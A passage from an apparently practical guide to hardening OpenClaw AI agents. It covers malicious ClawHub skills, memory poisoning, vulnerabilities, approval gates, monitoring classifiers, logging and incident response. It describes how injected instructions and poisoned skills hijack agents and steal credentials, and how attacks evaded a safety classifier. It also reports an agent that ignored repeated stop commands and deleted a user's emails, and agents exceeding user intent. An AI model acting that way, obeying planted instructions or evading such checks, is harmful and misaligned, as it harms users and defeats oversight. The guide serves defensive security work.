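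In an attack from the same example, an injected instruction makes the agent borrow access to private projects one after another and then try to publish the code. The agent gets into eight projects, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before the budget runs out. The fixed prohibition blocks the attempt to publish earlier, because publishing would complete the forbidden combination. The budget only limits how much the agent can read.

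These figures come from a short simulation with illustrative settings, and no one has yet measured the benefits or drawbacks on real agents. The prices may not change how models behave, or models may save budget by leaving work unfinished. An attacker could use up the budget to block legitimate tasks. The design also fails if the agent can find a credential that the system did not issue, such as an old key in a settings file.

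Operators can already use the better-supported parts of the idea, expiry dates and forbidden combinations, which work regardless of what the model does. For example, GitHub can issue an app a token that lasts one hour and covers only named projects, so an operator can grant access for each task within a fixed limit. The invoice agent probably doesn't need even this. A coding assistant with access to many private projects would benefit more, but an hour is long enough to copy a project. Access should require approval each time if its misuse couldn't be undone.

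## Skills, memory and software updates

The permissions an operator first sets suit the agent as it is at that time. Later, the operator may add a skill, the agent may save notes from its conversations, someone may loosen a setting to complete a task, or an update may replace the program. Any of these can change what the agent does, even if its list of permitted tools stays the same.

Changes to settings are the easiest to detect. The operator can keep an approved copy of the configuration where the agent's account cannot write to it, and check the running configuration against it regularly and after every update. Skills, memories and new versions are harder to check because they consist of text or code that the operator has usually not read.

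### What a skill contains

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical skill as a folder with a SKILL.md file that holds a name, a short description and instructions for a task. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. If the model judges from the description that the skill would help with the current task, the agent loads the full instructions into its context. The instructions may call for reading files, running the scripts or using other tools.

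An attacker can put the harmful part of a skill in its scripts or its instructions. Yang and colleagues describe a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to upload the spreadsheet to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. That skill needs no malicious code, so an antivirus program may not flag it.

A skill runs with the agent's authority because it has no account or permissions of its own. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that installing a skill therefore gives it complete control over the agent's identity, including any accounts the agent is signed in to. A skill gets less access on a hardened agent because the agent's tool policy and sandbox also apply to it.

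### The ClawHavoc campaign

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills. Around 1 February 2026, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, audited all 2,857 skills then on the site with help from his own OpenClaw agent, and validated every finding. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign. By 16 February, the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had risen to 824.

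Antiy's *ClawHavoc* reports that the attackers registered as ClawHub developers and uploaded skills in bulk. Koi's first count included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 28 fake updaters and 29 skills with names close to ClawHub's own. The skills' documentation looked professional but told users to install another program first. On Windows, this was a trojan that could record keystrokes, packed in a password-protected archive so that virus scanners could not inspect it. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, SSH keys, documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

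A sandbox protects against this trick only if the agent itself follows the instructions to install the extra program. If the operator installs it herself, it runs under her own account, and none of the agent's restrictions apply.

The other six skills worked differently. Two offered a prediction-market search that appeared to work, but a command hidden in the middle of the code gave the attacker control of the machine whenever someone ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address. An operator who checked only the installation steps would have missed these attacks.

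Koi counted uploads, so its figures don't show how many people installed a malicious skill. The number of malicious skills more than doubled in two weeks, but their share of the marketplace fell from about 12 per cent to less than 8 per cent. Such counts also depend on what the researchers call malicious. Yang and colleagues rechecked 157 skills that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious and agreed that only 95 were. They judged the rest harmless, risky without bad intent, or unclear.

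### What ClawHub's screening catches

According to OpenClaw's blog, ClawHub has added several scanners since the campaign. VirusTotal runs files through about 70 antivirus engines. NVIDIA's SkillSpector looks for hidden instructions and excessive powers. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, the newest addition, uses a language model to check whether a skill's behavior matches its description. ClawHub also applies its own fixed rules. Another model uses the evidence to label each skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

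*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports these labels for 67,453 skills as of 31 May, before Tencent's scanner was added. For each label, the table gives the share of skills that each scanner had flagged.

| ClawHub's label | Skills | VirusTotal | Fixed rules | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
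| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

The scanners rarely flag the same skills because they look for different things. VirusTotal recognises known malware in files, while SkillSpector mostly checks whether the instructions request too much power. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9 per cent were flagged by only one. An operator who relied only on VirusTotal, or only on the fixed rules, would miss about 90 per cent of the skills that the other two scanners flagged. SkillSpector alone would miss about 30 per cent, but it flagged nearly half of all the skills. The labels come from a model, not human reviewers, so the table shows what ClawHub decided but not how often it was right.

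Yang and colleagues tested the accuracy of six detectors on skills with known labels. Of the detectors that marketplaces use, Cisco's skill-scanner did best overall, missing 4.9 per cent of malicious skills and wrongly flagging 17.8 per cent of harmless ones. ClawHub doesn't use skill-scanner.

Results for one that it does use, AI-Infra-Guard, depended heavily on the model behind it. On one set of real marketplace skills, its F1 score was 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and both missed attacks and false alarms lower it.

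Even Cisco's error rates would produce too many false warnings on a real marketplace, where most skills are harmless. If 100 of 10,000 skills were malicious, a scanner with those rates would catch 95 of them but also flag about 1,760 harmless ones, so only one warning in 20 would be correct. SkillSpector recommended against installing 45.8 per cent of the ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues checked. Users who see that many warnings will probably start to ignore them. OpenClaw reported in spring 2026 that about 460 of the moderation cases it had closed in a month were appeals from authors whose skills it had wrongly flagged as suspicious.

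False alarms often arose because a detector flagged a sensitive action, such as reading a password, without checking whether the skill needed it. In some of the missed attacks, the detector had flagged the malicious behaviour but rated it too low to block the skill.

Running a skill and watching what it does gives better evidence than only reading it. In a small test in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a model that only read the skills had an F1 score of 0.70. Adding a record of what each skill did when it ran raised the score to 0.85, and adding static analysis as well brought it to 0.89. According to ClawHub's *AIG Scanner*, an audit page on the marketplace, ClawHub's review does not run the skill.

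Attackers have kept getting malicious skills onto ClawHub. In April, Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) reported that a full scan of the site had found known malicious samples and a newer, more covert generation. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further cases, two of which stole data from Macs.

### Controls on skills

A "clean" label therefore justifies considering a skill but not installing it without reading it. IMDA advises operators to use only trusted skills, those with public source code, a known publisher or verifiable evidence of how the package was built. It treats a skill as higher risk if it has not been maintained recently or requests permissions beyond its stated purpose.

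A known publisher makes deliberate malware less likely but does not guarantee careful work. Koc and colleagues describe a known OpenClaw maintainer's skill for controlling Roku televisions. The skill was genuine, but it accepted commands through Telegram without clear access control, and its documentation barely disclosed this. As of June 2026, ClawHub had proposed cryptographic signing for skills but not introduced it, so an attacker who took over a trusted publisher's account could have released a new version under that publisher's name.

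Readable source helps only if someone reviews it. The reviewer should read the skill's instructions as well as its scripts, look for code that accesses files, the shell, the network or credentials, and reject anything deliberately obscured. The reviewer should also reject any skill that downloads code or instructions when it runs, because its author can change that content after the review.

The operator should install a fixed version of each skill and turn off automatic updates, because a new version is a new package and needs a new review. ClawHub may list a new version before all the scans are complete; its page for one skill showed the VirusTotal results as still pending.

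Declared permissions are useful mainly for comparing a skill's access with its purpose. An operator has reason to question a calendar skill that declares shell access, for example. The declaration doesn't restrict the skill by itself, so the operator has to enforce the limit through tool policy, the sandbox and the connected accounts. If two skills need very different access, it is safer to give them to separate agents.

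An organisation with many agents can make these checks once by keeping an internal registry, a private store of reviewed skills in fixed versions. The agents install skills only from the registry, and network rules block the public marketplaces. If a reviewer finds a problem with a skill, the organisation can use the registry to see which agents have it.

Reviewers can run the marketplace's scanning software on their own machines. The documentation for OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) includes a test on a deliberately malicious skill that claims to summarise a spreadsheet but also prints every environment variable, where programs often keep keys. Cisco's scanner rated the skill safe with no findings, while SkillSpector advised caution and reported a high-severity issue in the script.

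OpenClaw's Skill Workshop lets an agent turn completed work into a proposed skill, which the operator can revise before applying it. If the work involved emails or web pages from strangers, the proposed skill may include the strangers' instructions, so it needs the same review as a downloaded skill.

### How a stored memory can act later

OpenClaw saves information between sessions to remember a user's preferences and continue earlier work. This memory makes prompt injection more dangerous because an attack can succeed after the agent has finished reading the malicious text.

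Suppose the invoice agent from the previous section reads a supplier's email with a hidden instruction worded as a standing rule about how the company handles its records. The agent does nothing harmful that day, but it saves the rule as a preference. Weeks later, the clerk asks for a financial report. The harness adds the saved rule to the context along with her request, and the model follows it as if she had written it. The original email is no longer in the conversation, so she is unlikely to see where the rule came from.

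IMDA warns that text stored through this technique, called memory poisoning, can survive restarts and work as a long-term backdoor. An attacker can also split an instruction across several messages, each harmless by itself, which the agent later combines. A filter that examines one message at a time may let all of them through. IMDA illustrates this with an invented example and gives no figures for how often it happens.

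Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes persistent memory as an accelerant for the lethal trifecta. Memory also makes Meta's Rule of Two harder to apply, because a session that seems to have no untrusted input can include text that a stranger wrote weeks earlier, as the clerk's does when she asks for her report. The operator should treat memory as untrusted unless someone has checked it.

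The most direct control is to have a person accept or reject each memory the agent proposes before it affects later sessions. This works best for a short list of lasting facts, such as a preferred report format, because nobody will carefully read hundreds of notes a week. The reviewer should see where each note came from, because a payment rule that came from an incoming email is suspicious even if its wording is ordinary. Notes should record facts and preferences, and any note that tells the agent to send, delete or pay something should go to the operator.

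Setting an expiry date on the agent's notes gives a poisoned note less time to do damage and makes fragments less likely to accumulate. The agent will also forget useful things, so the operator may want to keep reviewed notes longer and delete the rest after a few days.

Separate memories limit how far a bad note can spread. The agent that reads suppliers' emails should not write to the memory of the agent that enters payments, and two users who distrust each other should not share a memory. For high-stakes work, the operator can make the memory read-only or start each task with no memory. An invoice agent that takes its rules from a fixed file has little need to learn new rules from emails.

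A malicious skill can also write to an agent's memory, and removing the skill doesn't remove what it wrote. Rebuilding the agent after an attack therefore includes checking its memory.

### What the vulnerability counts show

OpenClaw's own code has had many flaws. IMDA reports that by late April 2026 a public database listed more than 400, each with a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known software flaw. More than 100 were rated high severity and more than 10 were rated critical, which IMDA describes as flaws that could let a remote attacker take over the system without logging in. A group of flaws called Claw Chain became public in May, after this count.

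The count shows that an installation left without updates soon accumulates known flaws, some of them serious. It is less useful for comparing OpenClaw with other agents, because the number of flaws found depends on how hard people look. A less popular agent may have few known flaws because nobody has examined it. In *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, Fort wrote in February that his company's AI system had found 15 flaws in OpenClaw in a couple of weeks, and that very few people were auditing the software although millions were running it.

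Raw totals can also mislead because they may include duplicates and flaws that affect few users. A list from the security company Corgea includes several OpenClaw flaws twice, with the second entry marked as a duplicate. One of the 31 flaws in Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in OpenClaw* (2026) exists only if the operator has added a particular sorting program to the list of safe commands.

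OpenClaw's maintainers argue that reports exaggerate the problem. Between 10 January and 30 April, they received 1,309 security reports, published 535 as real flaws and closed 746 as invalid. They closed 95 of the 109 reports submitted as critical. The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of danger, but 535 published flaws is still a large number for less than four months. The maintainers also decide which reports are valid, and their trust model excludes prompt injections that bypass no control, so the count leaves out cases such as an agent deleting a mailbox under its default settings.

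An operator learns more from checking which published flaws affect her version and enabled features than from counting all published flaws. The time between a flaw's disclosure and her update is also a better measure of her exposure than the total count.

### The Trail of Bits audit

In September 2026, OpenClaw announced that it had completed an audit by the security company Trail of Bits. The audit was part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI initiative to find and fix flaws in open-source software. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review findings before passing them to a project's developers. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported that the initiative found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects in its first week.

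ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of OpenClaw's announcement, reports 24 confirmed flaws, of which 2 were high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The auditors used OpenAI's Codex to help find flaws, then reviewed the results themselves. Versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 of OpenClaw fixed all the issues that needed action.

Several causes recurred:

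- Permissions did not always carry over from one step of a request to the next. With a flaw of this kind, a read-only task might start a second task that can write.
- The software sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, so a rule attached to one name could miss another.
- The resource that the software checked was not always the one it later used.
- Long-running tasks needed fresh permission checks, so that taking away someone's access would also stop work already in progress.

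These causes matter to operators because they affect the checks that hardening depends on. A correct setting may fail to restrict an agent if the software checks it only at the start of a long task. Limits outside OpenClaw, such as a restricted account or a firewall, still apply in that case.

The audit is better evidence than the number of reports, because experts searched the code systematically and confirmed what they found. But it covers only the code at the time, and OpenClaw has released new versions since. The auditors were also not fully independent of the project, since OpenAI runs the initiative, supports OpenClaw and employs its founder. The audit found no critical flaws, but this is weak evidence about the safety of the permissive defaults, which OpenClaw regards as intended behaviour.

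### Fast patching and change control

OpenClaw had released more than 100 updates by 27 April 2026, an average of at least one every two days since the first recorded change to its code. A hobbyist can install each update immediately, but staff at a bank or hospital usually have to test it, assess its risks and get approval first, a process called change control.

Delaying an update is risky because once OpenClaw publishes a fix, attackers can study the changed code to learn how to exploit older versions. But a release installed immediately can break a working agent or change a default. OpenClaw acknowledged problems with two releases in late April, 2026.4.24 and 2026.4.29, in a post about its "rough week".

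Long-term-support releases are the usual compromise in other software. Developers maintain an older version for years, adding security fixes but no new features, so each update is small and easier to test. Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, provides five years of standard support for such releases.

OpenClaw now publishes monthly "extended-stable" releases. OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* explains that the first, 2026.6.33, combined an existing June version with security and reliability fixes from later ones. The July line also received fixes prompted by the auditors' findings, so organisations using it did not have to move to version 2.0 to get them. ClawBeat's summary labels the July release "LTS", but OpenClaw presents extended-stable only as progress towards long-term support.

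OpenClaw supports each extended-stable release until the next one appears, and for at least one month. An organisation that takes six weeks to approve a version may therefore finish after support for it has ended. According to OpenClaw's *Release policy*, extended-stable covers the gateway, official plugins and Docker images but not the native apps.

Regulated operators therefore need a faster process for security fixes than for new features. They can pin the agent to an exact version, test the next extended-stable release as soon as it appears, and agree in advance who may approve an urgent fix within a day or two. If a serious flaw affects a feature they use and the fix is not ready to install, they can turn off that feature or stop the agent. A fix for a chat connector they have never enabled can wait for the normal schedule.

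Pinning means naming the full version number. The label "extended-stable" points to a different release each month, so two machines that install from it a few weeks apart may run different code. According to OpenClaw's *Versioned state, guarded upgrades*, the updater on the extended-stable channel verifies the exact package and reports an error if the release data is missing or inconsistent, instead of installing the latest version.

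Going back to an older version of OpenClaw may be difficult. An older release will not open a database from a newer one, so to undo an update that changed the database format, the operator needs a backup from before the update. She should test restoring that backup before she needs it. OpenClaw checks the integrity of the database copies in its backups, but its check of the whole archive does not detect changes to the contents of ordinary files.

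OpenClaw's version number also does not cover the language model. The provider of a hosted model may replace or retire a version on its own schedule, and the agent may then respond differently to the same instructions under the same permissions. The operator should choose a fixed model version if the provider offers one, and should test and approve any change of model separately.

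## Human approval, logs and recovery

Some tasks need access that could do serious harm. A company may want its agent to delete old records or email customers, but a sandbox or narrowly scoped token that allows correct deletions also allows mistaken ones. An approval gate lets a person decide whether an action goes ahead. If that person approves the wrong action, the operator needs a record of what happened and a way to stop the agent and repair the damage.

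### How an approval gate works

Suppose a clerk asks an OpenClaw agent to clear out old invoices. The operator has configured OpenClaw to run commands from a permitted list and ask before running any others. The steps below follow *Exec approvals*, as of November 2026, and an early-2026 description of the approval window, both from OpenClaw.

1. The model requests a command that deletes the folder "2019". The command is not on the list, so OpenClaw holds it and sends the operator an approval request.
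2. The operator sees the full command, the folder where it will run, the agent's name, the location of the program, and the machine and policy that apply.
3. She can allow the command once, always allow it, or deny it.
4. If she allows it, her approval covers that exact command in that folder. OpenClaw checks the program again just before it runs, and refuses if someone has replaced it since she approved.
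5. If she denies it, the command does not run. By default, OpenClaw treats no answer as a refusal.

The recheck prevents an attacker from getting a harmless script approved and then changing its contents. If OpenClaw cannot identify the one file that such a command will load, it refuses to run the command.

The approval window does not show the operator two things they need to know: how many invoices are in the folder, and whether the idea of deleting them came from the clerk or from an email the agent had read. Refusing a command blocks only that command. The model may try another with the same effect, which will run without an approval prompt if it is on the permitted list.

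These approvals apply to shell commands. An agent that sends email through another tool needs a separate gate, such as a plugin that intercepts the tool's calls. Sessions with full access can skip command approvals.

An agent that can control the screen might approve its own requests. On a Mac, OpenClaw hides its approval windows from the agent's screenshots and blocks OpenClaw's built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is pending. These protections don't cover browser automation or third-party automation tools, so an agent that needs approval for commands should not have unrestricted control of the computer.

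### The deleted inbox

In the February 2026 inbox incident, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens the earlier conversation to fit the model's context. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails.

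Willison reproduced her posts and a screenshot of the chat. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, told it twice to stop, and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". It kept running commands, including one to trash every email from before 15 February that was not on its keep list.

*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called this a "rookie mistake". The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but the entry's text is AI-generated. The main facts come from Yue herself.

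The screenshot shows the agent running shell commands, which an approval gate would have covered. OpenClaw stores the gate's rules in a database outside the conversation, where compaction can't remove them. But if she had put the whole email program on the permitted list, the agent could have deleted emails as well as searched them without approval. OpenClaw lets operators limit an entry to particular arguments, so they can permit searches and still require approval for deletions.

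IMDA warns that a model may bypass or "forget" an instruction to seek approval, and advises operators to enforce approval in the system where possible. A written rule can still reduce the number of bad requests that reach the approval step, so Wang and colleagues go slightly too far when they consider one "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

### Approval fatigue

Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 agent systems and found that 15 let a person approve an action when the agent is about to take it, but only five of the 59 papers they reviewed studied this kind of approval. Much of the newer evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude Code, which is proprietary but does the same kind of work as open-source coding agents.

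Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may reject many for reasons unrelated to safety.

A better test is whether people notice a dangerous command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them a coding task. Once in each session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

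Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when fresh. But they were working in a test environment and had less to lose than a developer protecting a live database. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing the prompts. The study shows that a click on "approve" is poor evidence that someone understood the command, but it does not measure how well an expert would review a few important actions.

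People also use permanent approvals to avoid prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. About 5 per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent to allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

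Since version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw's "always allow" option covers only the same command, with the same arguments, in the same folder. Permanent approvals for tools from MCP servers can be much broader. For example, when OpenClaw runs Codex, a user who always allows a tool that publishes web pages approves every page the agent later publishes with it.

Even a careful reviewer will miss something eventually. Suppose she misses 10 per cent of dangerous requests, and 20 of them reach her in a year. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance that at least one passes is:

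1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88, or 88 per cent

Halving her miss rate would lower the chance to 64 per cent, and halving the number of dangerous requests would lower it to 65 per cent. An operator can often halve the number of dangerous requests by removing access the agent does not need, which is easier than halving a person's miss rate.

In practice, misses probably cluster rather than occur independently, because a tired reviewer may approve several bad requests in one afternoon. If so, a year without misses is more likely than the formula gives, and so is a day when several dangerous actions get through.

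### Asking less often

IMDA recommends letting agents do low-risk work alone and requiring approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Its examples of actions that need approval are financial transactions, running code in live systems, deleting critical data and sending messages to outsiders on an organisation's behalf. An invoice agent could read invoices and draft entries freely but would need approval to pay a supplier or change the supplier's bank details.

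If the company requires approval only for payments above a certain amount, it should also limit the agent's total daily payments. Otherwise, a hijacked agent could split a large payment into several small ones.

Another option, for work that isn't urgent, is to batch the reviews. A clerk who sees the day's 30 payments in one list can compare them and may notice a duplicate that she would have missed in 30 separate prompts. The harness must then limit the agent to the payments she approved, because an approved list that exists only in the model's context restricts the agent no more than any other written instruction.

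The operator can also make actions reversible by having the agent save emails as drafts, move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or wait ten minutes before sending a message. Mistakes then do less harm, and fewer actions need advance approval. This works only if the agent cannot empty the holding folder, delete the backups or otherwise prevent recovery. It does not help with leaked data, because the operator cannot take back what a recipient has already seen.

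### A second model as the reviewer

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier that replaces most of Claude Code's approval prompts. Fixed rules allow the agent to read files and to edit those inside the project folder, where the user can review and undo changes through version control. The classifier checks riskier actions such as shell commands and web requests.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews that action again with more careful reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's requested actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. This prevents the agent from arguing for approval and keeps instructions hidden in a web page from reaching the classifier directly.

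When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

When Anthropic tested the original version, the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17 per cent figure is the most relevant to everyday mistakes, but it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate is uncertain.

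In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy a proposed code change has not approved overwriting the project's history.

In the August study, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to the testers (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers had approved. Combining the testers' decisions with the classifier's would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943, so human approval by reviewers like these adds almost nothing to the classifier.

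The classifier is still not reliable enough on its own for high-stakes work. With a miss rate of 11 per cent, the chance that at least one of 20 dangerous requests gets through is about 90 per cent, slightly worse than for the careful reviewer in the earlier example. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, published at launch, recommends using the feature in isolated environments. In August, Anthropic still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

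Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can manipulate the agent's model may be able to manipulate the reviewing model too. Hiding tool results from the classifier makes this harder but not impossible. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found attacks that got past the classifier. After Anthropic strengthened it, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using versions from July 2026. In Codex, 19.03 per cent of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with full access and 5.83 per cent with Codex's own automatic reviewer. No attacks succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded without it, so that part of the test provides little evidence about the classifier's effect.

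OpenClaw has a similar mode, called "auto", which is separate from the "auto" setting for where commands run. Commands on the permitted list run directly, and a reviewing model checks most others. The reviewer can allow a low- or medium-risk command once, deny it with a reason, or refer it to a person. Anthropic's error rates do not apply to this reviewer, because it uses different instructions and may use a different model. Operators should test the reviewer before relying on it.

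### Can human review scale?

TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) presents the case that human review will not suit companies that deploy agents by the thousands. Simple arithmetic supports this. If 1,000 agents each make ten requests a day, and each request takes 30 seconds to review, the company needs about 83 hours of review a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. The August study suggests reviewers would miss most of the dangerous requests.

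Wang and colleagues reply that people cannot leave the process entirely, because only the user knows what she wants. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out information that even a perfect model cannot supply. They cite research in which the ability to ask for clarification improved agents' task success by up to 74 per cent. They also note that, as of April 2026, no system in their survey relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. This last argument is weaker now that Anthropic has made auto mode the default on several plans.

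The scaling argument is convincing for routine commands but much less so for rare, irreversible actions. A finance manager can check five payments a day if she knows the suppliers and sees what each payment would change. Reducing the number of prompts is not enough, because testers missed many dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The reviewer also needs time, knowledge of the work, and a plain-language description of the consequences. For other actions, restricted access and automatic checks will usually protect an operator better than human approval.

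### What a useful log records

When an invoice folder goes missing, the operator has to find out whether the clerk requested the deletion, an attacker caused it or the model made a mistake. The table lists the information the operator needs for this.

| Information | Example | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | The clerk, through Slack, at 14:02 | Separates her requests from scheduled jobs and strangers' messages |
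| What the model requested | The exact command that deleted "2019" | The agent's own summary may be wrong |
| Which rule allowed it | One-time approval by the office manager | Identifies the setting or decision to correct |
| What happened | 412 files deleted, no errors | Shows what to restore |

A log that names the person or rule behind each action also makes it harder to blame the software for a human decision. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which companies avoid responsibility by saying the algorithm did it.

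OpenClaw divides this information between the gateway's log and the session transcripts. The transcripts contain messages and command output. According to OpenClaw's *Logging*, as of November 2026, a log entry can identify the machine, agent, session and chat channel. None of these standard fields records which rule allowed an action, so the operator should also keep dated copies of the configuration and the list of permanent approvals.

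According to VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.17*, earlier versions created transcripts that other users of the same computer could read, including any secrets in them.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

In May 2026, IMDA warned that OpenClaw by default saved its log in `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files that the computer clears when it restarts. An operator who restarted the machine to stop a misbehaving agent could therefore erase the log of the agent's actions. IMDA advised moving the log to a permanent folder, but in July OpenClaw's *Logging* still gave `/tmp/openclaw` as the default.

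By November, OpenClaw had moved the default log to `~/.openclaw/logs`, where it survives a restart. But OpenClaw deletes dated log files after 24 hours, so Friday night's log may be gone by the time an operator learns of a problem on Monday. After an upgrade, a program that collects logs from the old folder will also miss new entries until someone changes its settings.

The log is no safer from the agent in the new folder. Host commands normally run under the gateway's account, so a hijacked agent may be able to edit or delete it. IMDA's condition that an agent must not control its own safeguards applies to logging and the emergency stop as well as to network limits.

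The simplest way to protect the log is to send each entry to another machine as soon as OpenClaw writes it. The agent's account should be able to add entries there but not change or delete them. The operator can also check for missing entries by comparing the log with records from the mail provider, outbound proxy and accounting system. For example, if the mail provider shows 50 messages and OpenClaw's log shows 48, the log is incomplete. The operator has to choose how long to keep these records, subject to any legal duties.

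### Stopping, revoking and rebuilding

As Yue's case shows, a chat message is not a dependable emergency stop. The operator needs a method that does not depend on the model or the chat app, such as shutting down the agent's virtual machine from the cloud provider's website. OpenClaw and IMDA give advice on responding to an incident, which an operator can combine as follows:

1. **Stop the gateway.** End its process, or quit the Mac app if that app manages the gateway. If neither is possible, turn off the machine.
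2. **Cut off access.** Set the gateway to accept only local connections, turn off risky direct messages, and remove any rule that admits everyone.
3. **Revoke the credentials.** Replace the gateway token, chat logins, model provider keys and any other login the agent could read. Check that the old ones no longer work.
4. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs, transcripts and configuration to another machine before changing the damaged system.
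5. **Rebuild from a clean image.** Restore the machine or container from a copy made before the incident, then install current security updates.
6. **Check everything that survives the rebuild.** This includes memory, skills, scheduled jobs, shared storage and connected accounts.

If someone may have stolen a token, the operator should revoke it before stopping the gateway, or have a colleague revoke it while she stops the gateway. The token still works after she turns off the agent or deletes the agent's copy, so she has to revoke it at the service that issued it. She can often do this from a phone, which helps if she cannot reach the agent's machine.

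This step is much easier if the agent has its own accounts. If it shares the clerk's accounts, the company has to lock out the clerk as well, and may hesitate while the damage continues.

IMDA advises rebuilding after a compromise because a restart may run the same altered files again. Scheduled jobs are a particular risk because OpenClaw keeps them after the conversation that created them ends. A hijacked agent could have scheduled one that resumes the attack when the gateway starts.

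A backup is clean only if it was made before the attack. A later one, such as last night's, could restore a poisoned memory along with the data, so the operator needs logs that go back far enough to show when the agent first read the malicious text. Without such logs, the operator should rebuild the agent with an empty memory and restore only the business records that someone has checked.

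## The hardening checklist and how to test it

Before an agent's first real task, and again after any rebuild, the operator has to check whether the controls work on that installation. A setting may apply to the wrong session, or another setting may override it. The checklist below therefore gives a test for each control. The tests should run on a copy of the installation with invented data and test accounts, because a failed test may delete or send something.

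### The checklist

| | Control | Test that shows it works | Evidence to keep | Retest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gateway closed to outsiders | Scan every port from another network; connect with no token and with an old one | Scan results and refused logins | Any change of network, proxy or container |
| 2 | Permitted senders only | Message the agent from an unlisted account and from a new group | Test messages and gateway log | A new channel or change of members |
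| 3 | Supported version with security fixes | Compare the running version with the published flaws | Version number and list of flaws checked | Each release or serious flaw |
| 4 | Separate account with few rights | From that account, try to open a marked private file and gain administrator rights | Both refusals | Changes to accounts or shared folders |
| 5 | Only the tools the task needs | Request a denied action, then try to get the same result with another tool | Tool list and resulting files | A new tool, plugin or MCP server |
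| 6 | Sandbox for every session | Look for a marked host file from the main chat, a group chat and a scheduled job | Three failed reads | Changes to sandbox or session settings |
| 7 | Narrow, short-lived logins | Use the agent's token directly for a forbidden action, and again after it expires | The service's refusals | A new account or wider permission |
| 8 | Outbound connections limited to a list | Try an unlisted site, a bare IP address and another port | Proxy log and the receiving server's log | A new destination or proxy change |
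| 9 | Approval for irreversible actions | Request a test payment; deny it once and leave it unanswered once | Approval record and unchanged balance | A new permanent approval or payment tool |
| 10 | Reviewed skills in fixed versions | Try to install an unapproved skill | Refusal and list of reviewed versions | Each new skill or version |
| 11 | Checked memory | Put a harmless false rule in an email, then start a new session | Copies of the memory before and after | A change of model or memory settings |
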